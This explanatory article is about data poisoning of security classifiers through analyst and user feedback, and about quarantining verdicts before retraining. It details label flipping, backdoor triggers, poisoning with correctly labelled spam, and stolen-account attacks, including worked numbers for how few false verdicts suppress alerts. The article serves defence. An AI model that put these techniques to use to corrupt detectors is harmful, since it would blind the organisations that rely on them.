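# Quarantining analyst feedback before it retrains a security classifier

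## What is analyst feedback, and how does it reach a security classifier?

A security classifier is a program that sorts events on a computer network, such as emails, files, logins and connections, into malicious and benign. Engineers collect past events labelled with the right answer and train a model on them. When the model's score for a new event passes a threshold, the system raises an alert for a person to review. In larger organisations that person works in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors the network and responds to attacks. Analysts there examine alerts and judge whether the events are malicious or benign. Each judgement, stored with the account that gave it, is a verdict. Analyst feedback is the stream of verdicts that goes back into the system.

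Analyst feedback most often reaches the classifier through retraining, when engineers refit the model on newer events that analysts have labeled. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a survey of 87 core studies, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) found that systems that filter alerts are commonly trained on analysts' past decisions. Anyone who can influence those decisions can therefore affect how the retrained model classifies events.

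A classifier can raise an alert about something harmless (a false positive) or pass an attack as harmless (a false negative). A false positive wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but a false negative may do the organisation far more harm, so operators tend to accept large numbers of alerts. The survey cites measurements from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, traced back to true attacks. By contrast, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, used 74,909 alerts from a production system, and analysts had called almost exactly half of them threats. So no single share of "malicious" verdicts is normal across organisations.

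### From an alert to a training label

In an invented example, an employee in accounts receives an email that appears to come from a supplier and asks her to confirm new bank details through a link. The classifier extracts features from the message, such as the age of the sender's domain or a mismatch between the link's visible text and its target, and uses them to compute a score. The score passes the threshold, so the mail system holds the message and an alert goes to the analysts' queue. An analyst follows the link on an isolated machine, finds a copied login page and marks the alert malicious. The mail system deletes the message and its copies in other inboxes, and the SOC considers the case closed.

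The verdict stays in a database, though, with the message's identifier, the analyst's account and the time. Some weeks later, a scheduled job collects all the stored verdicts, pairs each one with the features of its message and passes the pairs to the training procedure, which uses the verdicts as labels. The next version of the classifier will probably give messages with similar features a higher score.

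No step in that chain checks whether the verdict was right. The survey therefore uses *y* for what an alert truly is and *ŷ* for what the analyst called it, and a training job of this kind receives only *ŷ*. Analysts overloaded with false alarms skim by severity or write rules that suppress whole groups of alerts, and their accuracy can fall over a shift. They also disagree for good reasons. *REFINE* (2026), a system that learns from analysts' decisions to escalate or dismiss alerts, treats conflicting labels as differences of judgment about which assets matter and how much risk to accept. A conflict between two analysts is therefore weak evidence that either is careless, and even weaker evidence that either is hostile.

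Verdicts are also limited because they mostly cover what the classifier already flags. A phishing email that the classifier lets through raises no alert, so no analyst rules on it unless the recipient reports it or a later investigation finds it.

SOCs rely on analyst feedback because attacks change, and a model that nobody updates remains fitted to last year's campaigns. Labels from elsewhere are a poor substitute. Ndichu and colleagues report that models trained in one SOC consistently fail to carry over to others, partly because they learn local quirks, such as a host that is always harmless because it is the company's own scanner. Good local labels are expensive and go stale, and Ghifiardi and Rachman point out that they arrive only after an analyst has done the review. The great advantage of analyst verdicts is that the SOC produces them anyway.

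In an undated post about its own products, the security company CrowdStrike says that every triage, escalation and remediation action by its managed-service analysts trains the models behind its AI agents. It claims 98% triage accuracy for one agent, and a footnote defines accuracy as agreement with the same analysts' decisions. That may be a sensible measure of whether the agent imitates the analysts, but it would not reveal a systematic error in their decisions.

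### Routes from a verdict to a model

The simplest way for feedback to reach a classifier is periodic retraining. *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) describes a typical version, built on a SIEM, the software that gathers an organisation's logs and alerts in one place. Analysts add or correct labels in a shared store. Every day the system compares the classifier's predictions with all the labels in the store, and if accuracy, averaged over the classes, falls below 90%, it trains new models on the updated labels and replaces the old ones. Because the system uses the same store for training and testing, a large enough batch of false labels would lower the measured accuracy, trigger retraining on those labels, and produce a model that scores well against them.

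A second design skips the batch and adjusts the detector after every single verdict. Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2018), in *Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization*, did this for an anomaly detector, a program that ranks events by how unusual they are. Theirs is a forest of random decision trees. Each tree splits the data with random tests until every event sits alone, and an event that ends up alone after few splits counts as unusual. Every branch carries a weight, 1 at the start, and the score of an event *x* is

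score(*x*) = −*w* · φ(*x*),

where *w* is the list of weights and φ(*x*) has a 1 for each branch that *x* passes through and a 0 for every other branch. An analyst examines the top-ranked event and gives a verdict *y*, which is +1 for malicious and −1 for benign. Under the simpler of the two loss functions in the paper, the update is

*w* ← *w* − η · *y* · φ(*x*),

with the learning rate η fixed at 1 and negative weights set to zero for scoring. The first benign verdict thus raises every weight on that event's path from 1 to 2. The event's score falls, and so does the score of any other event that shares branches with it, by an amount equal to the number of branches they share.

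Siddiqui and colleagues tried this on audit logs from three computers that a red team, a group of hired attackers, had broken into during an exercise. The first machine had about 137,000 processes, files and network connections, of which 42 belonged to the attack. Without feedback, the analyst had to check 42.7 items on average to reach the first malicious one. With feedback, it took 2.7. On the other two machines, feedback reduced the average from 61.8 checks to 8.1 and from 41.4 to 21. However, the analyst was simulated and took its answers from the true labels, so every verdict was correct. A false verdict would help the attacker just as quickly, because marking one of his files benign would push similar files down the ranking before anyone else had examined them.

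In a third design the feedback teaches the system when to ask. Learning to defer means that a model handles the alerts it can handle and passes the doubtful ones to a person. Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, built a version called L2DHF in which the deferral policy keeps changing with the analyst's answers. A predictive model first gives each alert one of five priorities, from critical to normal. The system then searches a repository of alerts that analysts have already validated, and if it finds a match, the analyst's earlier answer overrides the model's. For the remaining alerts a second model chooses between accepting the priority and deferring to the analyst. It learns by trial and error from a numerical reward:

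- A deferral that uncovers a wrong priority earns between 1 and 9 points, with the most for alerts that the analyst calls critical.
- A deferral in which the analyst agrees with the predictive model costs 5 points.
- Not deferring earns nothing.

The test simulated 12 weeks at about 400 alerts an hour, drawn from two public datasets of network intrusions. On one dataset, L2DHF gave 97.7% of the critical alerts it processed the right priority, against 84.1% for the predictive model alone. On the other it reached 100% against 62.4%, though it processed only 63% of the critical alerts there because the analyst's time was limited. The test had one analyst, a program that copied the datasets' true labels, as in the 2018 experiments. The results therefore suggest how much correct feedback can add, but the test did not measure the effect of incorrect feedback. Ndichu and colleagues place the study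 in the lowest of their three tiers of evidence.

A false "normal" label from an analyst, once in the repository, would override the predictive model on every later alert that matched it, without any retraining. An analyst could also lie more subtly by agreeing with the predictive model when it has wrongly called an attack normal. The deferral model would then lose 5 points for deferring the alert and learn to defer similar alerts less often.

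Jalalvand and colleagues criticise periodic retraining for its delay, since an analyst's insight does not affect the model until the next training cycle. For anyone worried about false verdicts, that delay is the main advantage of periodic retraining, because it gives an organisation time to review the verdicts before they change the model. Faster designs do not allow this time unless somebody adds a delay, which slows them somewhat.

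Verdicts can also influence detection without training a model. Analysts narrow noisy detection rules by hand, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) recounts an interview study of seventeen professionals at security service providers that described this tuning as ongoing and largely undocumented. Newer systems may keep feedback as text for a language model to read. Some features may also reflect past verdicts. In Ghifiardi and Rachman's data, the category that the SIEM assigned to an alert predicted the analysts' verdicts almost perfectly, scoring 0.995 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They checked that their own code did not derive the category from the verdicts, but they could not rule out that past verdicts had shaped the SIEM's categories, and they recommend an audit of this before such a system is deployed.

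### Poisoning and quarantine

*REFINE* explicitly assumes that nobody manipulates its alerts or labels. Without that assumption, analyst feedback is open to poisoning, in which an attacker deliberately shapes training data so that the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Three of its terms are enough to describe the poisoning of analyst feedback.

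Label flipping is a form of poisoning in which an attacker gives real events the wrong verdict, such as marking a phishing email benign. The attacker needs some control over a source, meaning the account, person or program that verdicts come from. An attacker can also poison the classifier with correctly labelled events, which requires no such control. For example, he might send hundreds of harmless newsletters that share a layout and a sending service with the phishing campaign he plans for next month. Analysts correctly mark them benign, and the next model associates those features with safe mail. A backdoor is a learned response to a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase in the footer. It makes the classifier pass any message containing the trigger and leaves its behaviour on other mail nearly unchanged. Ordinary accuracy tests would probably miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to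 contain the trigger.

A verdict in quarantine is stored and checked but cannot yet influence a model. Quarantine applies only to training, so when an analyst marks a message malicious, the mail system still deletes the message at once.

In outline, a pipeline built on this idea first records every verdict with its source and time. Programs then check the accumulated verdicts for duplicates, for clusters from one source or on one kind of event, and for conflicts with outcomes. An outcome is later evidence from outside the verdict, such as a confirmed intrusion or a forensic report. Reviewers examine what the checks find. Their recorded decision to let verdicts through, called the release, moves those verdicts into the retraining set, the exact collection of events and labels that engineers use to train the next version. Before this candidate replaces the old model, the engineers test it on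 a protected test set of verified examples that the feedback channel cannot reach.

In a survey whose literature search ran to April 2026, Ndichu and colleagues conclude that "a formalized, auditable feedback interface" is still missing. Such an interface would use the results of alert handling to tune detectors without opening blind spots that an attacker controls. They mainly mean the detectors that generate alerts, but a classifier that sorts alerts has the same problem. Some commercial products do feed verdicts back, but their vendors keep the tuning logic proprietary, so the gap is in public knowledge, and private practice may be better. Field evidence is also limited. Only 9 of the survey's 87 core studies used real SOC data or a working deployment, and only 7 had the analyst and the system adapt to each other.

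### A stolen account among twelve analysts

In an invented example, a company retrains its phishing classifier every four weeks on the verdicts of 12 analysts. Each analyst gives 800 verdicts in that time, so the retraining set has 9,600. An attacker has stolen one analyst's account, and 60 of its 800 verdicts mark messages from his own phishing campaign as benign. These messages are close variants of one another, which makes them an event family. Five other analysts have each marked three messages from the same campaign as malicious, 15 in all, and the remaining six have seen none of it.

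| Where one counts | All verdicts | Attacker's false verdicts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole retraining set | 9,600 | 60 | 0.6% |
| Stolen account | 800 | 60 | 7.5% |
| Event family | 75 | 60 | 80% |

The classifier's future scores for this campaign are likely to depend on the labels of similar messages, and among those the false verdicts outnumber the true ones four to one. An engineer who looks only at the whole set could easily take 0.6% for ordinary noise. But the true verdicts came from five analysts and the false ones from a single account. If the retrained classifier lets the campaign through, it will raise no more alerts about it for the five honest analysts to mark.

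## Who could corrupt the feedback, and what has been seen in practice?

Feedback can be corrupted in at least five ways. An attacker can steal an analyst's account. If the organisation also trains on reports from employees or customers, an outsider can send in false ones. An analyst can lie, for money or out of a grudge. An attacker who controls no account can send events that lead honest analysts to teach the classifier the wrong thing, and someone who breaks into the database of verdicts can change them. Spammers have used false reports against large webmail services several times. There is much less evidence for the other four routes.

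### What the attacker wants

Barreno's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2008), classifies attacks on learning systems along three axes. The first is whether the attack works through the training data (causative) or only exploits mistakes the trained classifier already makes (exploratory). The second is whether it gets something harmful past the classifier (integrity) or makes the classifier block something harmless (availability). The third is how specific the attack is, which ranges from one particular event (targeted) to any event in a broad class (indiscriminate). Poisoned feedback is always causative, but it can fall anywhere on the other two axes.

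Barreno treats the contest as a game. The defender chooses a training method, and the attacker chooses how to influence the training data and what to send afterwards. The defender then trains a classifier *f*, and the result of the game is a sum over the later events:

total cost to the defender = Σ C(*x*, *f*(*x*), *y*),

where *x* is an event, *f*(*x*) is the classifier's decision about it and *y* is the truth. As a simplification, Barreno assumes that whatever the defender loses, the attacker gains. False verdicts therefore earn the attacker nothing until a model trained on them is running and has events to misjudge. Which misjudgements he values depends on his goal:

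- **Letting attacks through.** The cost is high where *y* is malicious and *f*(*x*) is benign. The thief in the twelve-analyst example wants this for his own phishing campaign.
- **Blocking legitimate activity.** The cost is high where *y* is benign and *f*(*x*) is malicious. Barreno's example is a merchant who wants an intrusion detector to block customers on their way to a competitor's web shop.
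- **Getting the classifier switched off.** The errors are so many and so widespread that people stop using it. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in a paper that is also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out that a user whose spam filter swallows too much real mail will probably disable it and then see the spammer's advertisements. They showed in experiments on SpamBayes, an open-source filter, that poisoned training mail can do this.

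A SOC might respond to a noisy classifier by raising the threshold or suppressing a whole type of alert. Either change could be enough for the attacker, though the SOC would be unlikely to switch the classifier off.

NIST's current taxonomy (Vassilev et al., 2025) keeps integrity and availability, adds privacy, and also classifies attackers by what they control. An attacker who can only send events, and cannot set their verdicts, works under what NIST calls a "label limit".

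The two taxonomies classify some attacks differently. Suppose a hidden trigger makes a filter block a rival company's mail. Barreno would call this an availability attack because harmless mail gets blocked, while NIST puts backdoor poisoning under integrity. NIST also leaves attacks on the surrounding computer systems to ordinary cybersecurity, so it does not cover how an attacker gained control of the labels. A quarantine pipeline has to consider this, because the attacker's route to the labels determines which check they meet first.

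| Route | What the attacker controls | Main cost | First check he meets | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who may report content | Events, verdicts from his own accounts, timing | Accounts in bulk | Duplication and concentration | Real attacks on webmail filters |
| Stolen analyst account | Verdicts under a trusted name, until discovery | A convincing phone call or a bought password | Concentration by source | Real account takeovers, but no known poisoning |
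| Malicious insider | Verdicts, timing, sometimes outcomes | A bribe, or months of employment | Concentration, then conflict with outcomes | Offers of bribes and fake job applicants, but no known poisoning |
| Honest analyst deceived by crafted events | Events and timing | Sending events that analysts will see | Duplication within an event family | Experiments |
| Write access to the feedback store | Stored events, verdicts and times, perhaps outcomes | A deeper intrusion | Comparison with an independent record | No known case |

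### False reports from outsiders

Webmail providers let users mark messages as spam or not spam and use those labels to improve their filters. Anyone who can open an account can therefore supply labels.

In June 2010 Microsoft sued a spammer named Boris Mizhen and others over an attack on Hotmail. Microsoft alleged that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark their spam as legitimate by hand (Scarrow, 2010, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*). Scarrow, the Microsoft manager responsible for safety services, added that the filter was still blocking spam from the scheme. Virus Bulletin (2010) reported that an associate of Mizhen's also used the false verdicts to argue that the messages could not be spam, since so many users had moved them from the junk folder to the inbox. An organisation that counted user complaints, or the lack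 of them, as outcomes could have mistaken the same forged evidence for independent confirmation.

Other spammers used accounts that belonged to real people. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found that bots were using compromised accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The false votes let the spammers' servers keep sending for longer. The paper's detection method flagged 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. Such accounts have real owners, so a rule that distrusts new accounts would probably miss many of them.

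The best-known case is Gmail. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview by a Google researcher, describes spammer groups that reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to shift what the filter accepts. It reports at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but does not give the number of false reports or say whether any attempt got more spam through. The campaigns are good evidence that attackers try this, but they don't establish how well it works.

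He also saw the opposite, where people used feedback to get legitimate content punished. In 2017, a group of users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's rating in the app stores, and people on a black market discussed how to use Google against a competitor. Ratings differ from classifier labels, but if a company retrains on customers' abuse reports, its customers' rivals would be similarly tempted to file false reports.

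Attackers need many webmail accounts to corrupt the feedback because one account among many millions has almost no influence on the classifier. Limits on how much each account can do make attacks more expensive, and Bursztein attributes much of the black market in accounts and internet addresses to these limits. An outsider cannot open a mailbox at a company that trains on its employees' phishing reports, but if only a few dozen employees ever report anything, a handful of stolen mailboxes could supply a large share of the reports.

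### Stolen analyst accounts

Attackers have repeatedly taken over the accounts of security staff. In October 2023 Microsoft described the methods of Octo Tempest, an extortion group also known as Scattered Spider. Its members research an employee, imitate their speech on the phone and persuade the help desk to reset the employee's password and second login factor. They also buy passwords on criminal markets and take over phone numbers to receive reset codes, and in rare cases they threaten people at home. Once inside a security employee's account, they turn off protection products and create mailbox rules that delete the vendors' warning emails.

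Microsoft's *Octo Tempest Ransomware & Extortion* describes an attack on one company in which the intruders came about as close to giving a false verdict as in any documented case. They started with a help-desk call and eventually found the password for the company's endpoint detection and response (EDR) system, software that watches every computer for signs of attack. They changed the settings in its console to allow a known ransomware file to run. Alerts appeared, but the company was not watching the system closely and did not deal with them. The intruders then used the company's device management tool to send the ransomware to all its systems, and it encrypted those without adequate protection.

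Allowing the file in effect labeled it benign, but this only changed a setting, and no model learned from it. An attacker who wants a quick extortion and can exempt his malware today probably has little reason to wait four weeks for a retrained classifier that may or may not ignore it. Poisoning makes more sense for an attacker who wants to return, because a false verdict can affect the scores of similar events and stays in the database after the company has reset every password. An exemption for one file does not cover next month's variant, and it stays visible in the settings, where Microsoft advises investigators to look.

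Microsoft's accounts describe two methods that could defeat a pipeline's reliance on separate people. The intruders in the ransomware case altered the login system so that they could sign in as any user in the organisation. In the twelve-analyst example, such an intruder could submit five of the 60 false verdicts from each of the 12 accounts, and no account would stand out. Octo Tempest has also used a manager's compromised account to approve its own requests for password resets. An approval step for releasing verdicts would fail in the same way if the reviewer logged in through the system that the intruder controlled.

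The group was still active in 2025. Microsoft's *Protecting customers from Octo Tempest attacks across multiple industries* (2025) reported attacks on retail, food services, hospitality and insurance between April and July, and then on airlines.

Criminals also trade in access to security consoles. *Top Tier Target*, a 2025 report by the EDR vendor SentinelOne, described ransomware operators looking for ways into the company's platform. According to Lawfare, the report found that forums openly advertise such access for sale or rent. Many buyers want to test malware against the product in private, disconnected from the vendor so that it receives no samples. In Barreno's terms this is an exploratory attack, and these buyers are keeping their files out of the vendor's data. But SentinelOne told SecurityWeek that console access can also be used to disable protections or suppress detections.

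### Malicious insiders

An insider already has a password and an account with a long history of correct verdicts. According to SecurityWeek, criminals seeking access to security tools have sometimes offered insiders more than $20,000. An attacker could also get hired as an analyst, though this would be slower. SecurityWeek also reported that SentinelOne received about 1,000 job applications from 360 fake identities connected to North Korea. The company hired none of them, and the scheme's purpose was to earn money for the regime. The case shows how an attacker might get an analyst's job, but it isn't evidence that anyone has sought one to poison a classifier.

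Patience is of limited help to an insider when colleagues are handling the same campaign. If he gave only five false verdicts on the phishing campaign from the example, his colleagues' 15 true ones would outnumber them. He would do better to choose a campaign that nobody else is handling, where a few verdicts make up the whole event family. No colleague would then contradict him, and only an outcome could reveal that his verdicts were false. If he also writes the incident reports, he may control the recorded outcome too.

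Researchers have rarely studied this route. Huang and colleagues assumed that outsiders usually control only malicious examples, and they left the study of insiders who alter benign ones for future work.

There seems to be no public case of an attacker poisoning a classifier through a professional analyst's verdicts, whether by theft or bribery. Microsoft's accounts of Octo Tempest mention no false training labels. This is only mildly reassuring, because investigators search for malware, new accounts and changed settings, and have little reason to reread months of closed alerts. A false "benign" verdict also raises no alarm. There could easily be a case that attracted little publicity, especially a recent one.

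### Honest analysts and crafted events

An attacker without an account can still decide what analysts see, and may hope that they misjudge it. Huang and colleagues, who had ordinary email users in mind, thought it hard to trick people into labelling spam as legitimate. They thought it easier to get legitimate mail labelled as spam, for instance by scrambling a legitimate message and adding some spam-like material. But a phishing email that copies a real supplier's invoice is much harder to recognise than an advertisement, so hurried analysts may well also make the more dangerous mistake of labelling a malicious email as legitimate.

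An attacker can also poison a classifier with correctly labelled examples. Kaspersky's researchers did this to their company's own product in Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*. The target, DeepQuarantine, is a neural network that holds back suspicious emails while the spam filters update. The "quarantine" in its name refers to these emails, not to training data. The network classifies emails by their technical headers, including the headers' order, the name of the mail program and the message's identifier. Its training labels come from Kaspersky's anti-spam engine, not from analysts.

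In the scenario, the attacker wants the filter to hold back all mail from his employer's rival. He finds out what headers the rival's mail program produces and sends spam with similar headers to Kaspersky's customers. He puts something blatant in the body, such as a known phishing link, so that the engine will almost certainly label the message spam. The label is correct, but the network receives only the headers, so it learns to associate the rival's headers with spam.

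The researchers simulated this by adding imitation headers to their data:

- When the imitations made up more than 5% of the training data, the model became strongly inclined to hold the rival's real mail. For a training set of 100 million emails that means over 5 million messages, and the researchers thought their monitoring would probably notice.
- Some mail programs write the time into the message identifier. With the new model's release date as a trigger, 0.1% was enough to shift the model, or 100,000 messages on the same scale.
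- With a date one year later as the trigger, the tests before release showed no sign of the attack.

Precision (the share of the model's spam calls that are right) and recall (the share of spam it catches) hardly changed in the first two experiments. The researchers had put the same proportion of imitations into the test data, so that data had the same weakness as the shared store in *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection*.

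Kaspersky carried out this attack on itself and does not report that anyone else has tried it. Analysts would be no better protected than the engine, since they too would correctly label the messages spam. Comparing the labels with outcomes would not reveal a problem either. The best early sign is an unusually large group of events with nearly identical headers. Grouping events by sender address may not reveal the attack, because the attacker can send from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

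Automatic systems that learn rules from suspicious traffic have a similar weakness. Huang and colleagues describe an attack by Chung and Mok on Autograph, a program that wrote blocking rules for computer worms. The attacker's machine first scanned the network so that Autograph would flag it as infected, then sent packets that imitated legitimate traffic to a chosen service. Autograph then learned to block the legitimate traffic.

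Control over timing makes such attacks harder to see. Huang and colleagues experimented on a detector of unusual network traffic that used no labels. They added extra traffic along the path of a planned attack so that the detector would learn to treat large volumes there as normal. When this raised the average load by 10% for one week, the share of attacks the detector missed rose from 3.67% to 28%. They also spread the extra traffic over many weekly retrainings, adding a little more each week. Before each retraining, they removed everything that the previous week's detector had flagged. When the amount grew by 5% or 15% a week, the detector still deteriorated within a few weeks. Growth of 1% or 2% took much longer to have this effect but was harder to notice. A check that compares each batch only with the one before it would also have difficulty noticing such slow growth.

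### Write access to the feedback store

An attacker who can edit the feedback store can corrupt it without persuading or impersonating anyone. In the twelve-analyst example, he could change the 15 true verdicts to "benign", or delete them so that no disagreement remains. He could also alter the timestamps, and the outcomes if they are in the same database. Checks for duplication, concentration and conflict would then run on falsified data. His first obstacle would be a separate record of the store's earlier contents, provided he cannot edit that too.

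No public report seems to describe an intruder altering a security classifier's labels, but intruders do reach the kinds of systems that store them. Microsoft's 2023 report on Octo Tempest lists databases and cloud storage among the places the group takes data from, and describes how it used a victim's own automated data pipelines to send the data out. The group was stealing data to extort money, and Microsoft does not report that it altered any. A user account that can copy a table may not have permission to change it, so separate read and write permissions would stop some intruders from altering labels. Others may be able to change the training code or replace the finished model, which no check on verdicts would detect.

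## How little bad feedback does it take to change a classifier?

A single false verdict can do damage in systems that act on each verdict immediately, such as L2DHF or the anomaly detector that Siddiqui and colleagues built. A classifier that engineers retrain in batches is harder to change, because it fits thousands of verdicts together. Published attacks on such classifiers have needed from fewer than 50 messages to more than 20,000. The size of the training set explains little of that range. The number of honest examples that resemble the poisoned ones and the kind of model that learns from them matter more.

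### Spam that teaches a filter to block real mail

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked the open-source filter SpamBayes in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter on all its users' mail every week or so. The attacker can send mail to those users and write anything in the body, but cannot choose the headers. All of this mail enters the training set, correctly labelled as spam.

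SpamBayes splits each email into tokens, which are mostly words, and gives every word *w* a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam):

P(*w*) = N_H · N_S(*w*) / (N_H · N_S(*w*) + N_S · N_H(*w*))

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and N_S(*w*) and N_H(*w*) are the numbers of those that contain the word. The formula compares the fraction of spam that contains the word with the fraction of legitimate mail that does. A correction then pulls the scores of rarely seen words towards a preset value *x*:

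f(*w*) = (*s* · *x* + N(*w*) · P(*w*)) / (*s* + N(*w*)),

where N(*w*) is the number of training messages with the word and *s* sets the strength of the pull. For a word in a hundred messages the correction makes almost no difference.

SpamBayes classifies a new email using at most 150 of its words, the ones with scores furthest from 0.5. It ignores any word that scores between 0.4 and 0.6. A statistical test combines the scores of the selected words into one score for the message. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if it scores 0.15 or less, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" if it scores in between. Some mail programs put "unsure" messages in a separate folder that people seldom open.

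Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "quarterly" appears in 5 of the spam messages and 100 of the legitimate ones. Its score is

5,000 × 5 / (5,000 × 5 + 5,000 × 100) = 0.05,

so the word is strong evidence that a message is legitimate. The attacker now sends 101 spam messages that contain it, and the filter trains on them. There are 5,101 spam messages, 106 of them with the word, and the score becomes

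5,000 × 106 / (5,000 × 106 + 5,101 × 100) = 0.51.

That falls in the range that SpamBayes ignores, so the word no longer helps any email reach the inbox. The same 101 messages have very different effects on other words:

| Messages with the word before the attack | Score before | Score after | Attack messages as a share of all messages with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 spam, 3,000 legitimate | 0.40 | 0.41 | 2% |
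| 5 spam, 100 legitimate | 0.05 | 0.51 | 49% |
| 0 spam, 10 legitimate | 0.00 | 0.91 | 91% |

In every row the attacker controls 1% of the training set, but his share of the messages that contain the word varies. The attack hardly changes how the classifier treats a common word, but it turns a rare one, such as a customer's name, from evidence of legitimate mail into evidence of spam.

The filter scores each word independently, so an attacker can shift the scores of as many words as he can fit into a message. Nelson and colleagues showed that if he knows nothing about the victim's mail, his best choice is to include every word. They approximated this with a dictionary attack. One version put all 98,568 words of an English spelling dictionary into each message. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, which added slang and common misspellings.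 The training set had 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a research collection based on Enron's email. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, or 101 messages, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would then gain nothing from keeping the filter on.

As in Kaspersky's experiment, all the labels were true, so no check that asks only whether verdicts are accurate could have caught this attack.

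A simple limit on message length would have stopped this attack, though. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that at 2% control the Usenet messages held 6.4 times as many tokens as the whole original training set, which makes a single attack message about 300 times as long as a normal one.

The tokens in those 101 emails would have filled roughly 32,000 messages of normal length. A later experiment suggests that an attack using normal-length messages really does need numbers on that scale. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks Against Naive Bayes* (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2018) used the same mail collection, but gave each attack message the length of a real spam message and filled it with words drawn at random from the vocabulary of legitimate mail. The target was a standard naive Bayes filter, which also scores words separately but counts how often each one occurs. The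 filter's accuracy began to drop rapidly only above about 20,000 attack messages, more than the 15,977 clean messages in the training set. It dropped faster when the attacker used only words that were more common in legitimate mail than in spam. The comparison is rough because the two filters differ, but the claim that "1% is enough" clearly depends on messages so long that no real mail system ought to accept them.

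### Blocking one kind of email

An attacker who wants to block one particular email needs much less. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants to keep rival bids from reaching a customer. He sends the customer spam that names the competing companies, their products and their employees. The filter learns to associate those words with spam, and the rest of the customer's mail arrives as usual.

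They tested this focused attack on an inbox of 5,000 messages, with 20 legitimate emails chosen at random as targets. The simulated attacker guessed each word of the target correctly with a fixed probability. When he guessed 30% of the words and sent 300 messages, the classification changed for 60% of the targets. When he guessed half the words, 100 messages caused the target to be misclassified 32% of the time. With only 20 targets these percentages are rough, but they suggest that an attacker can succeed while knowing only part of the target email. The scores of the words he guessed rose a lot, while the scores of the words he missed fell only slightly. The group's proposed defence, which measures how each message affects the filter's accuracy, failed to identify the focused messages.

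*Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, by Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz, applies the idea to elections. Helios is an online voting system that emails each voter a link, a voter ID and a password. A voter who never sees that email cannot vote, and Helios takes no further action when someone doesn't vote. An attacker who knows how a group is likely to vote could therefore change a result by getting the group's invitations filtered as spam.

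Each attack message had 115 words, the average length of a real Helios email, and alternated words from the Helios templates with typical spam vocabulary. The researchers used Bogofilter, a filter that works on similar principles to SpamBayes and by default calls a message spam at a score of 99%. They trained it on thousands of messages from the Enron collection, then added the attack messages one at a time, testing the filter after each one on 12 genuine emails from four invented elections. Even when they trained the filter on the full collection, fewer than 50 attack messages were sometimes enough to push a genuine invitation above 99%.

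This was a feasibility test with one filter, and it assumed that the victim marks every attack message as spam. But Bogofilter can also be set to train on messages according to its own classification, and it would then train on the attack messages even if the victim marked none of them. Jonker and colleagues did not try the attack on Gmail, because users share its filter and a test might have blocked invitations to real elections.

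Helios invitations follow a fixed template, which made the words easy to guess. The same is true of much of the mail that a company needs to receive, such as invoices, password resets and automatic security warnings. In the twelve-analyst company, 50 verdicts are about 0.5% of a month's total, and in this attack they would all be correct.

### False verdicts on one campaign

Nelson and colleagues restricted their attacker to messages labelled as spam. They note that attack messages labelled legitimate could be more dangerous because they could get spam into the inbox. Someone who controls an analyst's account can produce such labels directly.

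In the twelve-analyst example, the phishing campaign received 60 false verdicts and 15 true ones. Suppose the classifier is a decision tree, which tests events' features to sort them into small groups called leaves. A leaf's score is the share of its training events labeled "malicious". If one leaf holds only this campaign, true verdicts on all 75 messages would give it a score of 100%. With the 60 false verdicts, its score is 15/75, or 20%, and next month's messages from the same campaign will get that score too.

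In general, *m* true verdicts and *k* false ones give the leaf a score of *m* / (*m* + *k*). To push it below an alert threshold *t*, the attacker needs

*k* > *m* · (1 − *t*) / *t*.

This formula does not include the total number of verdicts in the training set. If the company trained on 9.6 million verdicts instead of 9,600, the attacker would need the same number of false ones, as long as the honest analysts still saw only 15 messages from his campaign. An engineer can therefore learn almost nothing about the attacker's chances from the overall share of suspicious verdicts.

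The threshold makes a large difference:

| Alert threshold | False verdicts needed against 15 true ones | Share of all 9,600 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 136 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 0.17% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.02% |

At a threshold of 0.1, the 60 false verdicts fail to suppress alerts, because a leaf with a score of 0.2 still raises one. A SOC that raises its threshold to spare its analysts false alarms therefore reduces the number of false verdicts an attacker needs.

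Real classifiers don't always give each campaign its own leaf. If the attacker's messages resemble other phishing, their leaf may also hold, say, 300 correctly labelled messages from other campaigns, and its score would be 315/375, or 84%. The attacker does better if his campaign has distinctive features, because the tree can then separate it from the rest. His false verdicts encourage this split. Dividing phishing messages doesn't improve the model's fit when they are all labelled "malicious", but it can when a cluster of them is labelled "benign". A model with fewer or larger leaves would be less likely to make such a split, but it would also be slower to learn about real campaigns that only a few analysts have seen.

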